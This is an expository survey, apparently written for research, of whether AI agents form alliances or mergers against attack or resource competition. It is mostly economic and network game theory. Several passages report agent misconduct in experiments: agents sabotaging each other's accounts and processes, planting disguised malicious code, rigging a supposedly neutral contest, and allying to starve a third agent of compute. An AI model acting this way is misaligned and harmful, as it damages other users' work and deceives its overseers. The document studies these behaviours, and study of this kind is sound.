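# Whether autonomous agents form groups to defend against cyber attack, merger or resource competition

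## Groups, alliances, mergers and threats

AI agents are computer programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose those steps themselves. As developers put more of them onto the same machines, codebases and markets, agents with different owners and tasks interfere with one another, and some attack others. Whether such agents join forces without being told to is a new question, but economists and political scientists have long studied how people, firms and states form alliances. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) surveys formal models from both fields.

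Three agents with different owners might share one server, where agent A analyses sales data, agent B tests software and agent C translates documents. A begins to take most of the processor time. When B's jobs slow it down, A kills them, and later it locks B's account. C still works, though slowly. B can resist alone, give up or call for a human. C has more options because it can help B, stay out of the conflict, or reach an agreement with A at B's expense. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) treats a simpler version of this situation, in which two players with separate budgets face a common opponent. With a third party present, a player can form an alliance, reveal information to a competitor or hand over some of its resources, none of which is possible in a two-player game.

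Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment close to this case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. Over four hours the agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that killed competing processes in a loop, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted the endings into force, passivity (all but one agent give up), truce and no settlement. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The categories don't include an alliance of two agents against the third, so the experiment gives no rate for it. There was also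 no single aggressor for two victims to unite against, since all three agents had equally valid instructions to take over the program.

### Kinds of group

An *agent* here is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines agents similarly and adds that they perceive their environment and use tools as needed. In a *language-model agent*, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) chooses the actions, and software tools carry them out. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) counts agents as one multi-agent system if they decide independently and interact, either through messages or by changing an environment they share, such as a server.

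A group is *self-organised* when it forms by the agents' own choices, with no instruction or design that assigns them to it. Engineers have long used the word in much the same way. *Self-organization in multi-agent systems* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2005) defines it as a process by which a running system changes its organisation "without explicit external command". It calls the process strong if the system also has no internal central controller, and weak if it has one, as with termites that build around signals from their queen. If B and C agree to watch over each other's jobs, the pair is self-organised in the strong sense. If C takes its orders from B, the pair is self-organised only in the weak sense, and if the server's owner instructed them to watch over each other's jobs, it is not self-organised at all. Groups that form in response to a prompt can be hard to classify.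 In another of its experiments, Anthropic prompted agents building a computer game to form teams, but the agents chose whom to work with.

A *coalition is* any set of agents that coordinate their choices, for any reason and for any length of time. B and C form one as soon as each holds back its heavy jobs until the other has finished. A coalition is an *alliance* if its members keep their own goals and control their own actions. In an alliance, B still wants its tests run, C still wants its documents translated, and either can leave. A *merger* replaces several agents with one decision-maker that has one goal. B and C might hand their accounts and task lists to a single new process, which decides whether tests or translations run next. They would then no longer exist as separate agents, so neither could leave. *Absorption* is a merger that a stronger agent imposes on a weaker one, as when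 A rewrites B's instructions so that B's account and processor share serve the sales analysis. Locking B out is not absorption, because B keeps its goal and loses only the means of pursuing it.

Real cases will not always fit these categories. In several of Anthropic's episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle their conflict with a performance contest between the three languages. In one episode, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but still favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up the program and with it the tasks their users had set them. The outcome resembled a merger in that only one goal survived, but all three agents still existed and the losers had consented.

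Merger can be both a threat and a defense. If agent A threatens to take over agent B, B might merge with agent C, because a single agent with the resources of both may be able to resist A. Unlike an alliance, this merger would end B's existence as a separate agent, as a takeover by A would. But by merging with C, B may keep some influence over the resulting agent's goal.

### Three threats

A cyber attack threatens an agent's control over its own processes and the integrity of its data and instructions. *Cyber Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, covers attempts to disrupt, disable, destroy or maliciously control a computing environment, to destroy the integrity of data and to steal controlled information. Agents can share much of the protection. If agent B warns agent C of an attack, the warning remains just as useful to B, and a filter at the entrance to the server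 protects every agent behind it. Some defences protect only one agent, such as the processor time that B reserves for restoring its own files. Groups also have weaknesses that a lone agent lacks. Schroeder de Witt warns that privacy leaks, poisoned data and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) can spread from agent to agent.

Absorption threatens an agent's existence as a separate agent. B and C could protect each other here too, for instance by each keeping a copy of the other's instructions and restoring them if A overwrites them. This works only while both keep resisting A, and A can offer C good terms for not helping B.

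It is unclear, though, whether a language-model agent treats the end of its separate existence as a loss. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) put models in a fictitious world where each instance must earn credits to pay for its own upkeep and shuts down when its balance falls below zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if that brought 10,000 extra credits to an instance that the prompt called its "continuation". It almost never did so when the prompt called the other instance a "fork" but otherwise described it identically. Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter current models' behaviour. If so, we have little basis for predicting how hard such an agent would resist absorption.

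Resource competition is over compute, money or bandwidth. It is often a *contest*, in which each side spends resources to raise its chance of winning a prize. If B uses an hour of processor time, C cannot use that hour, whereas both can use the same warning. A group can still cut waste. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and no other means of coordinating, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and had 117 jobs accepted. An agreement to take turns would have helped all of them.

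A group can also shut out other agents. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three language-model agents queue for one graphics processor. Each agent needed six hours for a first job and four for a second, but only 20 hours were cheap, enough for two agents. An agent that had just finished a job could move another to the head of the queue. In four of six trials, the agent that went first used this power, always to move the agent at the back ahead of the one in the middle, and in several logs it gave "Creating an ally" as its reason. When the move was free, the agent that had been helped tended to return the favour, the pair used up the cheap hours and the third agent never finished.

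The alliance was attractive because it let two agents finish their second jobs, when otherwise none would have. In the original order, all three would have completed their first job by hour 18, leaving two cheap hours. That was too little time for anyone's second job, and nobody could have paid the later price. Under the alliance, the third agent could not afford even its first job.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and free riding

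Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *payoff* is a number that measures how well an outcome meets an agent's goal. A set of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can raise its payoff by changing only its own choice. *Free riding* means benefiting from what a group provides while contributing less than one's share.

Suppose that A's interference costs B and C 10 units of work each, that stopping A saves both of them the loss, and that doing nothing counts as a payoff of 0. What follows depends on how the defence works. (The table leaves out equilibria in which agents choose at random.)

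| What it takes to stop A | Both act | Only one acts | Neither acts | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units of effort, from one agent or split equally | 4 each | −2 for the one that acts, 10 for the other | 0 each | Neither acts |
| 8 units of effort, from one agent or split equally | 6 each | 2 for the one that acts, 10 for the other | 0 each | One acts, the other free rides |
| 6 units from each, and both must act | 4 each | −6 for the one that acts, 0 for the other | 0 each | Both act, or neither does |

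The threat is equally large in all three rows, but the outcomes differ, so the size of a threat alone does not determine whether a group will form. When stopping A takes 12 units, B and C would both gain from a joint defence, but each does better by leaving the work to the other. When it takes 8, one agent defends both and no group forms. Joint action is stable only when the defence needs both agents, and even then an agent that expects the other to do nothing does best to do nothing too. Binding promises, or future dealings in which C can return B's help, may make cooperation possible in the harder cases.

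A similar test applies to groups that already exist. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) has six language-model agents consider in each round whether to stay in their group or move, and only one agent moves at a time. A division into groups is *Nash-stable* if no agent would gain by moving alone, but two agents might still gain by leaving together. A claim that a coalition is stable therefore means little unless we know which agents may leave together.

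Whether agents form a group depends as much on their goals as on the effort involved. Goals are *rival* if one agent's success lowers another's, and *non-rival* if all can succeed. A, B and C could all finish on a large enough server, so they are in conflict because resources are scarce. The agents in Anthropic's turf war had rival goals. They were told to turn the same program into three different things, so more hardware would not have helped. If B and C have rival goals, each strengthens a future opponent by helping the other against A.

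### When a threat explains a group

Agents also group for reasons that have nothing to do with danger, such as shared training, imitation, collusion or the gains from pooling work. A group is *threat-driven* only if it meets three conditions:

1. The threat, or evidence that it was coming, reached the agents before they grouped.
2. The group lowers its members' exposure to that threat, by making harm less likely or less severe than it would be for each agent alone.
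3. Without the threat, the group would have been absent or weaker.

The requirement that the threat come before the group rules out some cases. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the OpenAI agents that coordinated an attack on Hugging Face in 2026 seem to have sought one another out mainly after getting stuck on their task. The requirement that the group reduce its members' exposure rules out others. If B and C respond to A's attack by pooling their remaining jobs to finish sooner, but leave both accounts as open as before, they have formed a coalition after a threat without defending themselves against it.

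Whether the group would have existed anyway is the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with runs that lack the threat. If agents form a group in 40 of 100 runs under attack and in 38 of 100 runs without one, the attack explains almost none of the grouping, however often the agents mention it. The experiment with the queue for the graphics processor lacks this comparison. Hours were scarce from the start and the alliance protected its two members, but every run had the same 20 cheap hours. Huang and colleagues varied the price of the favour instead, and the alliance was only temporary at $80, so the price of allying mattered. Testing whether scarcity also mattered would require giving the same agents 30 cheap hours, enough for all three. The agents' stated reasons don't settle the question either, since in some trials the first agent wrote that it moved the other up the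 queue to unsettle its competitors at no cost to itself.

Perrault and Wilder set out the logic of such comparisons for cooperation in general. One of their designs keeps the description of the other model fixed and changes only whether future partners will see the agent's choices. GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to the other model's credits when future partners would see its choices, which suggests that reputation was one of its reasons. This inference assumes that publicity affects behaviour only through reputation, and Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several designs that rest on different assumptions. The same caution applies to threats, because an attack that halts B's jobs also leaves B idle and gives it something to write to C about. Either effect could lead B and C to form a group without any thought of defence.

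### Copies of one model

If B and C run on the same language model and both block A within the same minute, they may have reached the same decision separately rather than planned a joint defence, because copies that meet the same situation tend to do the same thing. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on the computer game, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), agents decided independently whether to try for a scarce resource, without knowing its capacity or how many others wanted it, and still fell into opposing "tribes". A coalition requires coordination, which means that B's choice depends on what C does or on what B expects C to do. An experimenter can test for this by hiding C from B, or by changing C's behaviour, and seeing whether B still acts as before. Similarity can also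 work against the group. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other and still all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment.

Copies of an agent may still act as a group without exchanging messages. An agent that knows its counterpart reasons as it does may cooperate because it predicts that the counterpart will too. Perrault and Wilder suggest testing why such a pair cooperates by setting the copy's reward against the agent's own. The agent should then stop cooperating if it helped only because copies share its goals, but continue if it values the group's success for its own sake. Anthropic's turf war was not designed as that test, but it shows that sharing a model does not guarantee cooperation. The three agents in each episode were instances of the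 same model, and conflicting orders led them to sabotage each other.

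## Models of alliances against a common rival

Suppose agents A, B and C all want the same block of processor time, and each values it at 1. In the standard economic model of such a contest, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, an agent's chance of winning equals its own effort divided by everyone's total effort. Effort can be any resource an agent uses up, such as money or computing work, and losers don't get theirs back. If the agents put in efforts a, b and c, B wins with probability b/(a + b + c), and its expected payoff is that probability minus b. Bloch uses a general version of this model to work out which alliances agents will form.

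### Three equal agents and one prize

Let S be total effort, a + b + c. When B spends a little more, its chance of winning rises by (S − b)/S² per unit, so B adds effort until that figure falls to 1, the amount each unit subtracts from its payoff. The agents are identical, so each spends a third of S. Substituting b = S/3 gives S = 2/3, so together they spend two thirds of the prize's value. Each agent spends 2/9, wins a third of the time and nets 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9 on average.

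When B and C ally against A, they combine their efforts and split the prize equally if they win, but each still chooses its own effort. B would gain only 1/2 from winning, so it adds effort until (1/2) × a/S² = 1. A would gain the whole prize, so it adds effort until (b + c)/S² = 1. A therefore puts in twice as much effort as the two allies combined. Total effort falls to 1/3, with 2/9 from A and 1/18 from each ally. The allies win a third of the time, and each nets 1/2 × 1/3 − 1/18 = 1/9, the same as before the alliance.

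The alliance gains nothing because its members free ride. Each ally bears the full burden of its own effort, but half of what that effort wins goes to its partner, so both hold back. The burden can also fall unevenly, since only the sum of the allies' efforts matters. If B contributed the whole 1/9, its net payoff would be 1/18 and C's would be 1/6.

B and C do much worse if they must fight each other for the prize after beating A. In that second contest, each would spend 1/4 and win half the time, netting 1/4 on average. Beating A is therefore worth only 1/4 to each ally, so they spend 1/50 each against A's 4/25 and win one time in five. Each nets an average of 1/5 × 1/4 − 1/50 = 0.03.

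Finally, B and C might act as a single contestant, because they have merged or because a binding agreement fixes their efforts. The pair and A then each exert effort of 1/4 and win half the time, so the pair nets 1/4 on average, or 1/8 for each agent.

| What B and C do | Effort of each | Chance that B or C wins | Payoff of each | Payoff of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay alone | 2/9 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
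| Ally, split the prize, choose efforts separately | 1/18 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| Ally, then fight each other for the prize | 1/50, then 1/4 after a win | 1/5 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Decide as one | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

A gains in every case because B and C put less total effort into competing against it when they are allied than when they are separate. Even when they decide as a single agent, their combined effort falls from 4/9 to 1/4, and A gains far more from the alliance than its members do. Each of the three agents would therefore rather see the other two ally than join an alliance itself.

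### The alliance formation puzzle

The result also holds when the agents are unequal. Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, studied three-player conflicts in which allies who win must then fight each other. They found that no two players would gain by allying, both when the players differed in strength and when two of them had similar preferences. Even without free riding, the second fight can cancel the gain from allying. If the three agents had fixed and equal strengths, a lone agent would win a third of the time. An allied pair would win two thirds of the time, but each ally would then win the second fight only half the time, so its overall chance of winning would still be one third.

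Yet people, firms and states often form alliances, and economists call this mismatch between the model and actual behavior the *alliance formation puzzle*. Each proposed explanation changes one assumption of the model.

One answer is a sharing rule that rewards effort. Under a rule that Bloch takes from Nitzan, the winning group divides a fraction α of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to effort. Each ally nets 1/9 both at α = 1, which is the equal split, and at α = 0, where each in effect competes for itself. Total effort is (2 − α)/3, and the allies do best at α = 1/2, where each nets 1/8. This is as much as they would get by deciding as one, but each keeps control of its own effort. However, someone must measure the efforts and enforce the division after the victory, when the ally that would lose from it no longer needs its partner.

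Such rules can also start a race between groups. Lee showed that if agents form two groups of equal size and each group chooses its own rule, both choose α = 0, although both would be better off with equal splits. With two pairs of agents, each agent then nets 1/16, the same as if no groups existed.

Group sentiment has a similar effect. If B and C each care about the other's payoff as much as their own, B counts the whole prize as a gain when it decides how much to spend, and each ally again nets 1/8. If each cares half as much about the other's payoff as about its own, each nets about 0.122. A *group reward*, a training signal that rewards an agent for its group's success, would work the same way if the agent learned to pursue it. Konrad, in *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances*, includes such favouritism among the factors that shape alliances. Ke, Konrad and Morath, in *Brothers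 in Arms*, found far less free riding in the laboratory than theory predicts.

Allies may also have complementary strengths. In a 1998 model by Skaperdas, each agent's strength is fixed, and two agents ally only if pooling their strength gives them more fighting power than the sum of their separate powers. Suppose that fighting power is the square of strength, and that A, B and C have strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. If each fights alone, they win 55%, 38% and 6% of the time. If B and C pool their strength against A, then fight each other if they win, A, B and C win 42%, 50% and 8% of the time, so both allies gain. Under power formulas of this kind, Skaperdas found that the two weakest agents always ally. *Coalition formation in the presence of continuing conflict* reaches a similar result for three players. With four, the equilibrium mainly takes one of two forms: the three weaker players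 join against the strongest, or the strongest and the weakest join against the other two.

When agents choose their efforts, the complementarity they need to gain from an alliance depends on whether they share the prize or fight over it after winning. Suppose that each unit of effort by B and C counted double once they allied. If they split the prize equally, each would net 3/16, well above the 1/9 it gets alone. If they had to fight over it, each would net only 1/18, and their effort would have to count more than five times as much as it does alone before the alliance left them better off.

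Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, show that budgets of an intermediate size can also make an alliance worthwhile. In their model, the highest spender wins for certain. If the prize is 1, A's budget is 0.4, and B and C have 0.25 each, A can outspend either of them alone, so both expect to net nothing. Together they can outspend A by contributing just over 0.2 each. They then fight each other with fresh budgets of 0.25, spend everything and win half the time. This fight is worth 0.25 to each, so after subtracting the 0.2, each ally nets 0.05, and A nets nothing. B and C could not outspend A even together if their budgets were below 0.2, and if their budgets were above 0.3, they would spend so much on fighting each other that beating A would not be worth the cost.

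All these answers assume that agents know how strong a potential ally is. Konrad and Morath (2018) drop that assumption and find that strong players have an incentive to stand alone, so a player who seeks an ally reveals weakness. Weak players may then stand alone too, to look strong, and both tendencies discourage alliances.

An alliance can also benefit its members by preventing a fight. Political scientists have modelled a challenger A, a target B and a potential ally C whose cost of fighting varies at random between 0 and 1. Suppose that A would defeat B 80% of the time if B fought alone but only 50% of the time if C helped, and that C values B's survival at 1. Helping is then worth 0.3 to C, so C helps only when its cost of fighting is below 0.3, which happens 30% of the time. In Smith's version, which Bloch summarises, C bears an extra "honor cost" if it breaks a promise to help. If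 that cost is 0.4, C helps 70% of the time, and A has less reason to attack. Morrow instead treats the alliance as a signal that C's cost of fighting is low, because C offers an alliance only in that case. Fearon compared the two approaches and found that countries on average do better by making it costly to back down later ("tying their hands") than by sending costly signals.

### Allies on separate fronts

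In most of these models, allies are also rivals, because the prize that one receives is lost to the other. The *General Lotto* game removes this conflict by having B and C fight A on separate fronts, so B's success takes nothing from C. Each front consists of several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins its value. Players need to stay within their budgets only on average, so they bid at random and opponents cannot predict their bids. If one side brings a budget x to a front worth V and the other brings y, the side with x wins on average V × x/(2y) when x ≤ y, and V × (1 − y/(2x)) when x > y. A sees the budgets of B and C before dividing its own between the two fronts.

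Shah and Marden (2026), in *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games*, give an example in which A has a budget of 1 and fights B and C on separate fronts. B has 0.4 on a front worth 12, and C has 1.6 on a front worth 10. Without an alliance, A sends 0.88 against B and 0.12 against C, so B wins 2.74 and C wins 9.61. If C gives B 0.69, more than 40% of its budget, A does best by sending everything against B. C then wins all 10 and B wins about 6.5, so both gain from the transfer.

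The gift works by changing where A's spending brings the highest return. Before the gift, A outspent B by so much that further spending against B brought diminishing returns, so A spent the rest of its budget against C. Once B is stronger, A can spend its whole budget against B without reaching that point. The gift therefore works only if A notices it. If A kept its old division, C would win only 9.32, less than without an alliance.

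C's interests also diverge from B's. A gift of 0.2 is enough to draw A away from C completely, so C would win its full 10 while B would win only 3.6. A gift of 0.69 maximises their joint payoff, but anything beyond about 0.2 benefits only B and puts C at risk of giving too much. If C gave 0.70, A would turn most of its budget on C, whose winnings would fall to about 5. Shah and Marden study which transfers can help, but leave open how the players would agree on one.

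A transfer benefits both players only under certain conditions, which *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War*, by Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026), sets out. Write x for budgets and v for the values of the fronts, and let C be the player with more budget per unit of value. Any helpful gift must then come from C, and three cases arise:

- If A's budget is at most √(v_B x_B x_C / v_C), A already attacks only B. C wins everything on its front and cannot gain from a gift.
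- If A's budget exceeds that threshold by no more than x_C, a gift can help both if (x_B + x_C)/x_A is greater than 2√(v_C x_B / (v_B x_C)).
- If A's budget is larger still, a gift can help both if 1 − x_B/x_C is greater than that same square-root expression.

The middle case applies in the example above, and 2 is well above 0.91. An alliance is most likely to be worthwhile when C is much richer than B and B's front is more valuable, because that front can then draw A's attention.

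Players can also give each other contests. If B stops competing for contests worth 7.6 and leaves them to C, the two reach the same maximum joint payoff as with the gift of 0.69. Shah and Marden prove that gifts of budget and gifts of contests always allow the same maximum joint payoff. Giving budget alone or contests alone raises both players' individual payoffs only in limited sets of games, but combining the two can do so in almost every game.

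The effect also holds under other rules for winning. In *Strategic Coalitions in Networked Contest Games*, Díaz-García, Bullo and Marden (2024) use the standard contest rule, which is based on the ratio of the two sides' efforts. In their example, two players with budgets of 6 and 1 face an adversary with a budget of 6, over prizes worth 2 and 10 respectively. When the richer player gives 1 unit of its budget to the poorer, its own payoff rises from 1.77 to 1.86, and the recipient's rises from 1.61 to 2.63. They also prove that such gifts can help two players who fight each other directly, provided that a chain of other rivals also connects them.

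Losses in transit are more damaging. In *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games*, Shah, Paarporn and Marden (2024) give the adversary a budget of 1 and the two players budgets of 0.5 and 1.5, on fronts worth 1 and 1.2. A gift from the richer player can help both players if all of it arrives, but no gift helps both if half of it is lost. By their formula, about 51% must arrive for both to benefit.

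Hakobyan and colleagues also consider players who misjudge one another's budgets. They look for gifts that help both players whatever the true budget is, within some margin of error. With budgets of 0.4 for B, 1.2 for C and 1 for A, such a gift exists if A's budget may be 20% higher or lower than believed, but not if it may be 40% off. Their formula puts the limit at about 24%. The limit comes from the possibility that A is weaker than believed. If A had only 0.6, it would attack B alone, and C would gain nothing from a gift. The limit for errors about the ally's budget is higher in this example, at about 74%.

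They also prove that for any margin of error below 100%, some games still have a gift that is certain to help both. The proof does not show that such games are common, and the set of them shrinks as the uncertainty grows. The gifts it relies on may be very small, so the certain benefit may be small too.

### Which alliances last

An alliance that benefits its members can still break up if some of them can do better elsewhere. A division of payoffs is in the *core* if no set of agents could break away and secure more for each of its members. Sometimes no such division exists. Suppose A, B and C must divide a payoff of 1, and any two of them can impose a division. B and C agree on half each. A, which gets nothing, offers C 0.6 and keeps 0.4, so C switches. B then offers A 0.5, and A switches too. Every division is unstable, because at least one agent receives something and the other two can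 divide that share between themselves. If all three split the payoff equally, for example, any two can raise their shares from 1/3 to 1/2.

This instability can protect the weak. Niou and Ordeshook, whose work Bloch summarises, modelled countries that can seize the resources of others once their coalition holds more than half of the total. They found that a country survives if and only if it belongs to some *minimal winning coalition*, one that would no longer win if any member left. With resources of 40, 35 and 25, any two countries form such a coalition, so all three survive. If the larger two threaten the smallest, it can make one of them a better offer. With resources of 30, 30, 30 and 10, any two of the larger countries can win without the smallest, so it belongs to no minimal winning coalition and does not survive.

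Nash stability is a weaker test in one respect, because it considers only agents that move alone. In the usual definition, a group cannot refuse a newcomer. Suppose any group with a majority splits the payoff of 1 equally among its members. The group of all three is then Nash-stable, since an agent that leaves alone gets nothing, although two agents leaving together would each gain. The pair of B and C is not Nash-stable, because A can raise its payoff from 0 to 1/3 by joining. If B and C could turn A away, no single move would break the pair.

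With equal splits, the majority example is a *hedonic game*, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own group. Some hedonic games have no stable division into groups. Suppose A most wants to pair with B, B with C, and C with A. Each prefers its second choice to being alone, and nobody wants a group of three. If A and B pair up, B leaves for C, then C leaves for A, then A leaves for B, and the cycle repeats.

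Such cycles cannot occur if any two agents are worth the same to each other and each agent's payoff is the sum of what its fellow members are worth to it. Whenever an agent gains by moving to another group, the total value of all pairs that share a group rises by the same amount. That total cannot rise forever, so agents that move one at a time eventually reach a Nash-stable division.

In the contest over processor time, an agent's payoff depends on how the others group themselves, so the game is not hedonic. A alone nets 1/9 if B and C also fight alone, but 4/9 if they ally and split the prize. Any prediction therefore needs an assumption about how the others will react when an agent leaves. Suppose all three agree to share the prize without fighting and get 1/3 each. An agent that leaves would net 4/9 if the other two stayed together, but only 1/9 if they split up as well. Bloch finds that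 an agreement among everyone is always an equilibrium if one departure dissolves the group. Sánchez-Pagés (2007) finds in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests* that if the rest of the group stays intact, the only stable outcome is for every agent to fight alone.

Foresight can hold smaller alliances together. Garfinkel (2002) argues that free riding can make alliances stable because it reduces the severity of the conflict. In the contest with three agents, A got that benefit. If four agents form two pairs, both sides put in less effort, and each agent nets 3/32 even if allies must fight each other afterwards, compared with 1/16 if all four fight alone. An agent that left its partner would net 1/4 as long as the opposing pair stayed together. But that pair would then break up too, because its chance of winning would not be worth the effort, and everyone would be back at 1/16, so an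 agent that foresees this stays with its partner.

An alliance can be stable at some sizes but not at sizes in between. Bloch considers a single alliance among ten agents, which dissolves if any member leaves. The value of a win to each member falls slightly as the alliance grows, from 0.91 in a pair to 0.79 in a group of six. Alliances of two and of six to nine are stable, but those of three to five are not. A pair might therefore be unable to grow into a group of six by adding one member at a time.

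### When the models predict a group

The case for an alliance is strongest when the prize is non-rival, meaning that one ally's use of it leaves no less for the others. If B and C could each use all of the processor time after beating A, each would net 3/8 even without an agreement about effort. When allies have to divide the prize, the models predict a group if the members can enforce a rule that rewards effort, care about each other's payoffs, or have complementary strengths, or if neither alone can commit more resources than the rival but together they can. When allies face the adversary on separate fronts, the models predict a group if the richer ally can draw the adversary away from itself by strengthening the poorer one. A defensive alliance can also hold together if its members would lose something by breaking their promises.

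Models of alliances against a common rival predict no lasting group when equal agents choose their efforts separately and must then fight each other over the prize. They predict the same when agents face the rival on separate fronts and the richer agent is already safe. Under majority rule, some pair always has enough votes to take everything, but no particular pair lasts.

A common rival can weaken or strengthen the reason to ally, depending on the model. In the contest over processor time, it weakens it. Without A, B and C would each net 1/4 by fighting and 1/2 by sharing, so an agreement would be worth 1/4 to each. With A present, an agreement to split the prize is worth nothing, and even acting as a single decision-maker adds only 1/72 to what each would get alone. In the General Lotto game, B and C would ally only because of A, since without A each would win everything on its own fronts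 and have no use for a transfer.

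## Models of joint defence against cyber attack

Unlike processor time, a warning or a patch (a software change that closes a security flaw) stays useful to the agent that shares it. But allies need a connection to help each other, and an attacker who takes control of one ally can use that connection to reach another. A group benefits its members only if the help they get from each other outweighs this added risk.

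### Protection that depends on a partner

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, model agents whose safety depends on one another's precautions. Their main example is an airline that can screen the bags it checks in but not those that arrive from other airlines. Computers on a network have a similar problem. Suppose B and C exchange files, and each can pay for protection against direct attacks. An unprotected agent suffers a direct breach with probability p and infects its partner with probability q. The partner's own protection doesn't prevent this infection, because it doesn't cover files from inside the group. A breach or infection costs the victim L, and a second one does no further damage.

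With p = 0.4, q = 0.2, L = 100 and protection priced at 36, the expected costs are:

| | C buys protection | C does not |
|---|---|---|
| B buys protection | 36 for each | 56 for B, 40 for C |
| B does not | 40 for B, 56 for C | 52 for each |

When neither agent has protection, each loses an average of 40 to direct breaches. Infection adds 12 rather than 20, because it causes additional loss only in the 60% of cases without a direct breach.

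If C is protected, buying protection saves B pL, or 40, which is more than the price of 36. If C is unprotected, buying protection saves B only p(1 − q)L, or 32, because one time in five an infection from C causes the loss anyway. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one in which both agents buy protection and one in which neither does. Each agent is 16 better off when both buy it.

An agreement can move B and C to the better equilibrium without enforcement, because neither gains by breaking it. B only has to believe that C is more likely than not to protect itself. When protection costs between 40 and 52, the agreement must be binding, because the agents face a prisoner's dilemma. At a price of 45, for example, each agent's cost is 45 with an agreement and 52 without one, but B could cut its own cost to 40 by breaking the agreement. Below 32, both agents protect themselves without an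 agreement, and above 52, protection costs them more than it saves.

A group can also change its members' incentives. If protection costs 36, a penalty of slightly more than 4 for unprotected members makes protection the best choice whatever the partner does. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could require precautions and let members refuse business from anyone who doesn't take them. If B cuts its link to an unprotected C, protection is again worth 40 to B, though B loses whatever it gained from the link. Paying the weaker member may work better. If protection costs B 30 and C 45, only B buys it, and B's expected cost is 50 while C's is 40. If B pays C 10 to protect itself, B's cost falls to 40 and C's to 35.

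The problem changes when copying a patch costs much less than finding one. Suppose that finding a patch costs 36 and installing a copy costs 2. If B expects C to do nothing, its best choice is to find the patch and give it to C. This costs B 36, compared with 52 for doing nothing and 56 for keeping the patch to itself. Sharing the patch benefits B because a protected C can't infect it. But each agent would rather install a copy at a cost of 2 than search at a cost of 36, so they may both wait for the other to start.

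Free riding also returns if protection stops infections from partners as well as direct attacks. In Kunreuther and Heal's example of vaccination, people have little to gain from a vaccine once enough others are immune, so some get it and others don't, even if all of them are identical.

In a larger network, each unprotected member further lowers the value of protection. With the numbers above, protection is worth 40 × 0.8^k to an agent with k unprotected partners, or 16.4 for four partners and 5.4 for nine. The value approaches zero as k grows. For airlines it would stay near 33, because a bomb destroys only one plane, while a virus can damage every computer it reaches.

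If some agents in a group protect themselves, the rest may do so too. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, call the smallest set of agents that can have this effect the *minimum critical coalition*. Suppose ten agents can each buy protection for 20 and none has it. Protection is worth more than 20 to an agent only if at most three of its partners are unprotected. If six agents commit to buying it, each of the other four has only three unprotected partners, so it buys protection too. The six need a binding commitment only until the first of the four joins them, because each of the six then has only three unprotected partners and does best to keep its protection. If only five commit, each of the other five has four unprotected partners and stays unprotected.

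### Networks planned by a designer

Kunreuther and Heal's agents are already connected. Other economists ask who should connect to whom when an attacker can study the network before choosing targets. *Attack, Defence, and Contagion in Networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) models a single designer who chooses all the links and decides which nodes to defend. When a defended node is attacked, each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the resources there, as in the contest over processor time. If the attacker wins, its forces survive and move on to neighbouring nodes. The value of a connected group rises faster than its size, for instance with the square of the number of members. In large connected networks, the best design, or one very close to it, is a star, in which one hub is linked to every other node and receives all the defence.

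*Conflict and Networks* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier, 2015) explains the result by comparing the star with a network with two linked hubs. If attacker and defender have equal resources, the star's hub survives half the time, and nearly the whole network survives with it. If the designer splits the defence between two hubs, the attacker can split its forces too, and after capturing one hub it can attack the other with all the forces it has left. Overall, the two-hub network falls completely half the time, half of it survives a quarter of the time, and all of it survives a quarter of the time. If a network's value is the square of its size, the star keeps about 50% of its value on average and the two-hub network about 31%.

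*Robust Networks*, an earlier draft of the same model, shows that a designer without any defences should split the network into separate groups of equal size, and into smaller ones as the attacker's budget grows. In a network of 12 nodes, suppose each group's value is the square of its size and the attacker can destroy one whole group per unit of budget. The best design is then two groups of six against a budget of one unit, four groups of three against two units, and six pairs against three.

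A network with a protected centre can also be the best design when attacks don't spread. In a model by Dziubiński and Goyal, a successful attack eliminates only the node it hits. If defence is affordable and reliable, a designer builds a network with few links and protects either its centre or every node. If defence is expensive compared with links, the designer builds a dense network in which all nodes have similar positions.

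Independent agents may not build the good networks that these results describe. An agent that chooses its own security counts only the losses it bears, not losses across the whole network as a designer would. Dziubiński and Goyal (2017) find that leaving defence to individual nodes can make the network as a whole much worse off.

### Networks that agents build themselves

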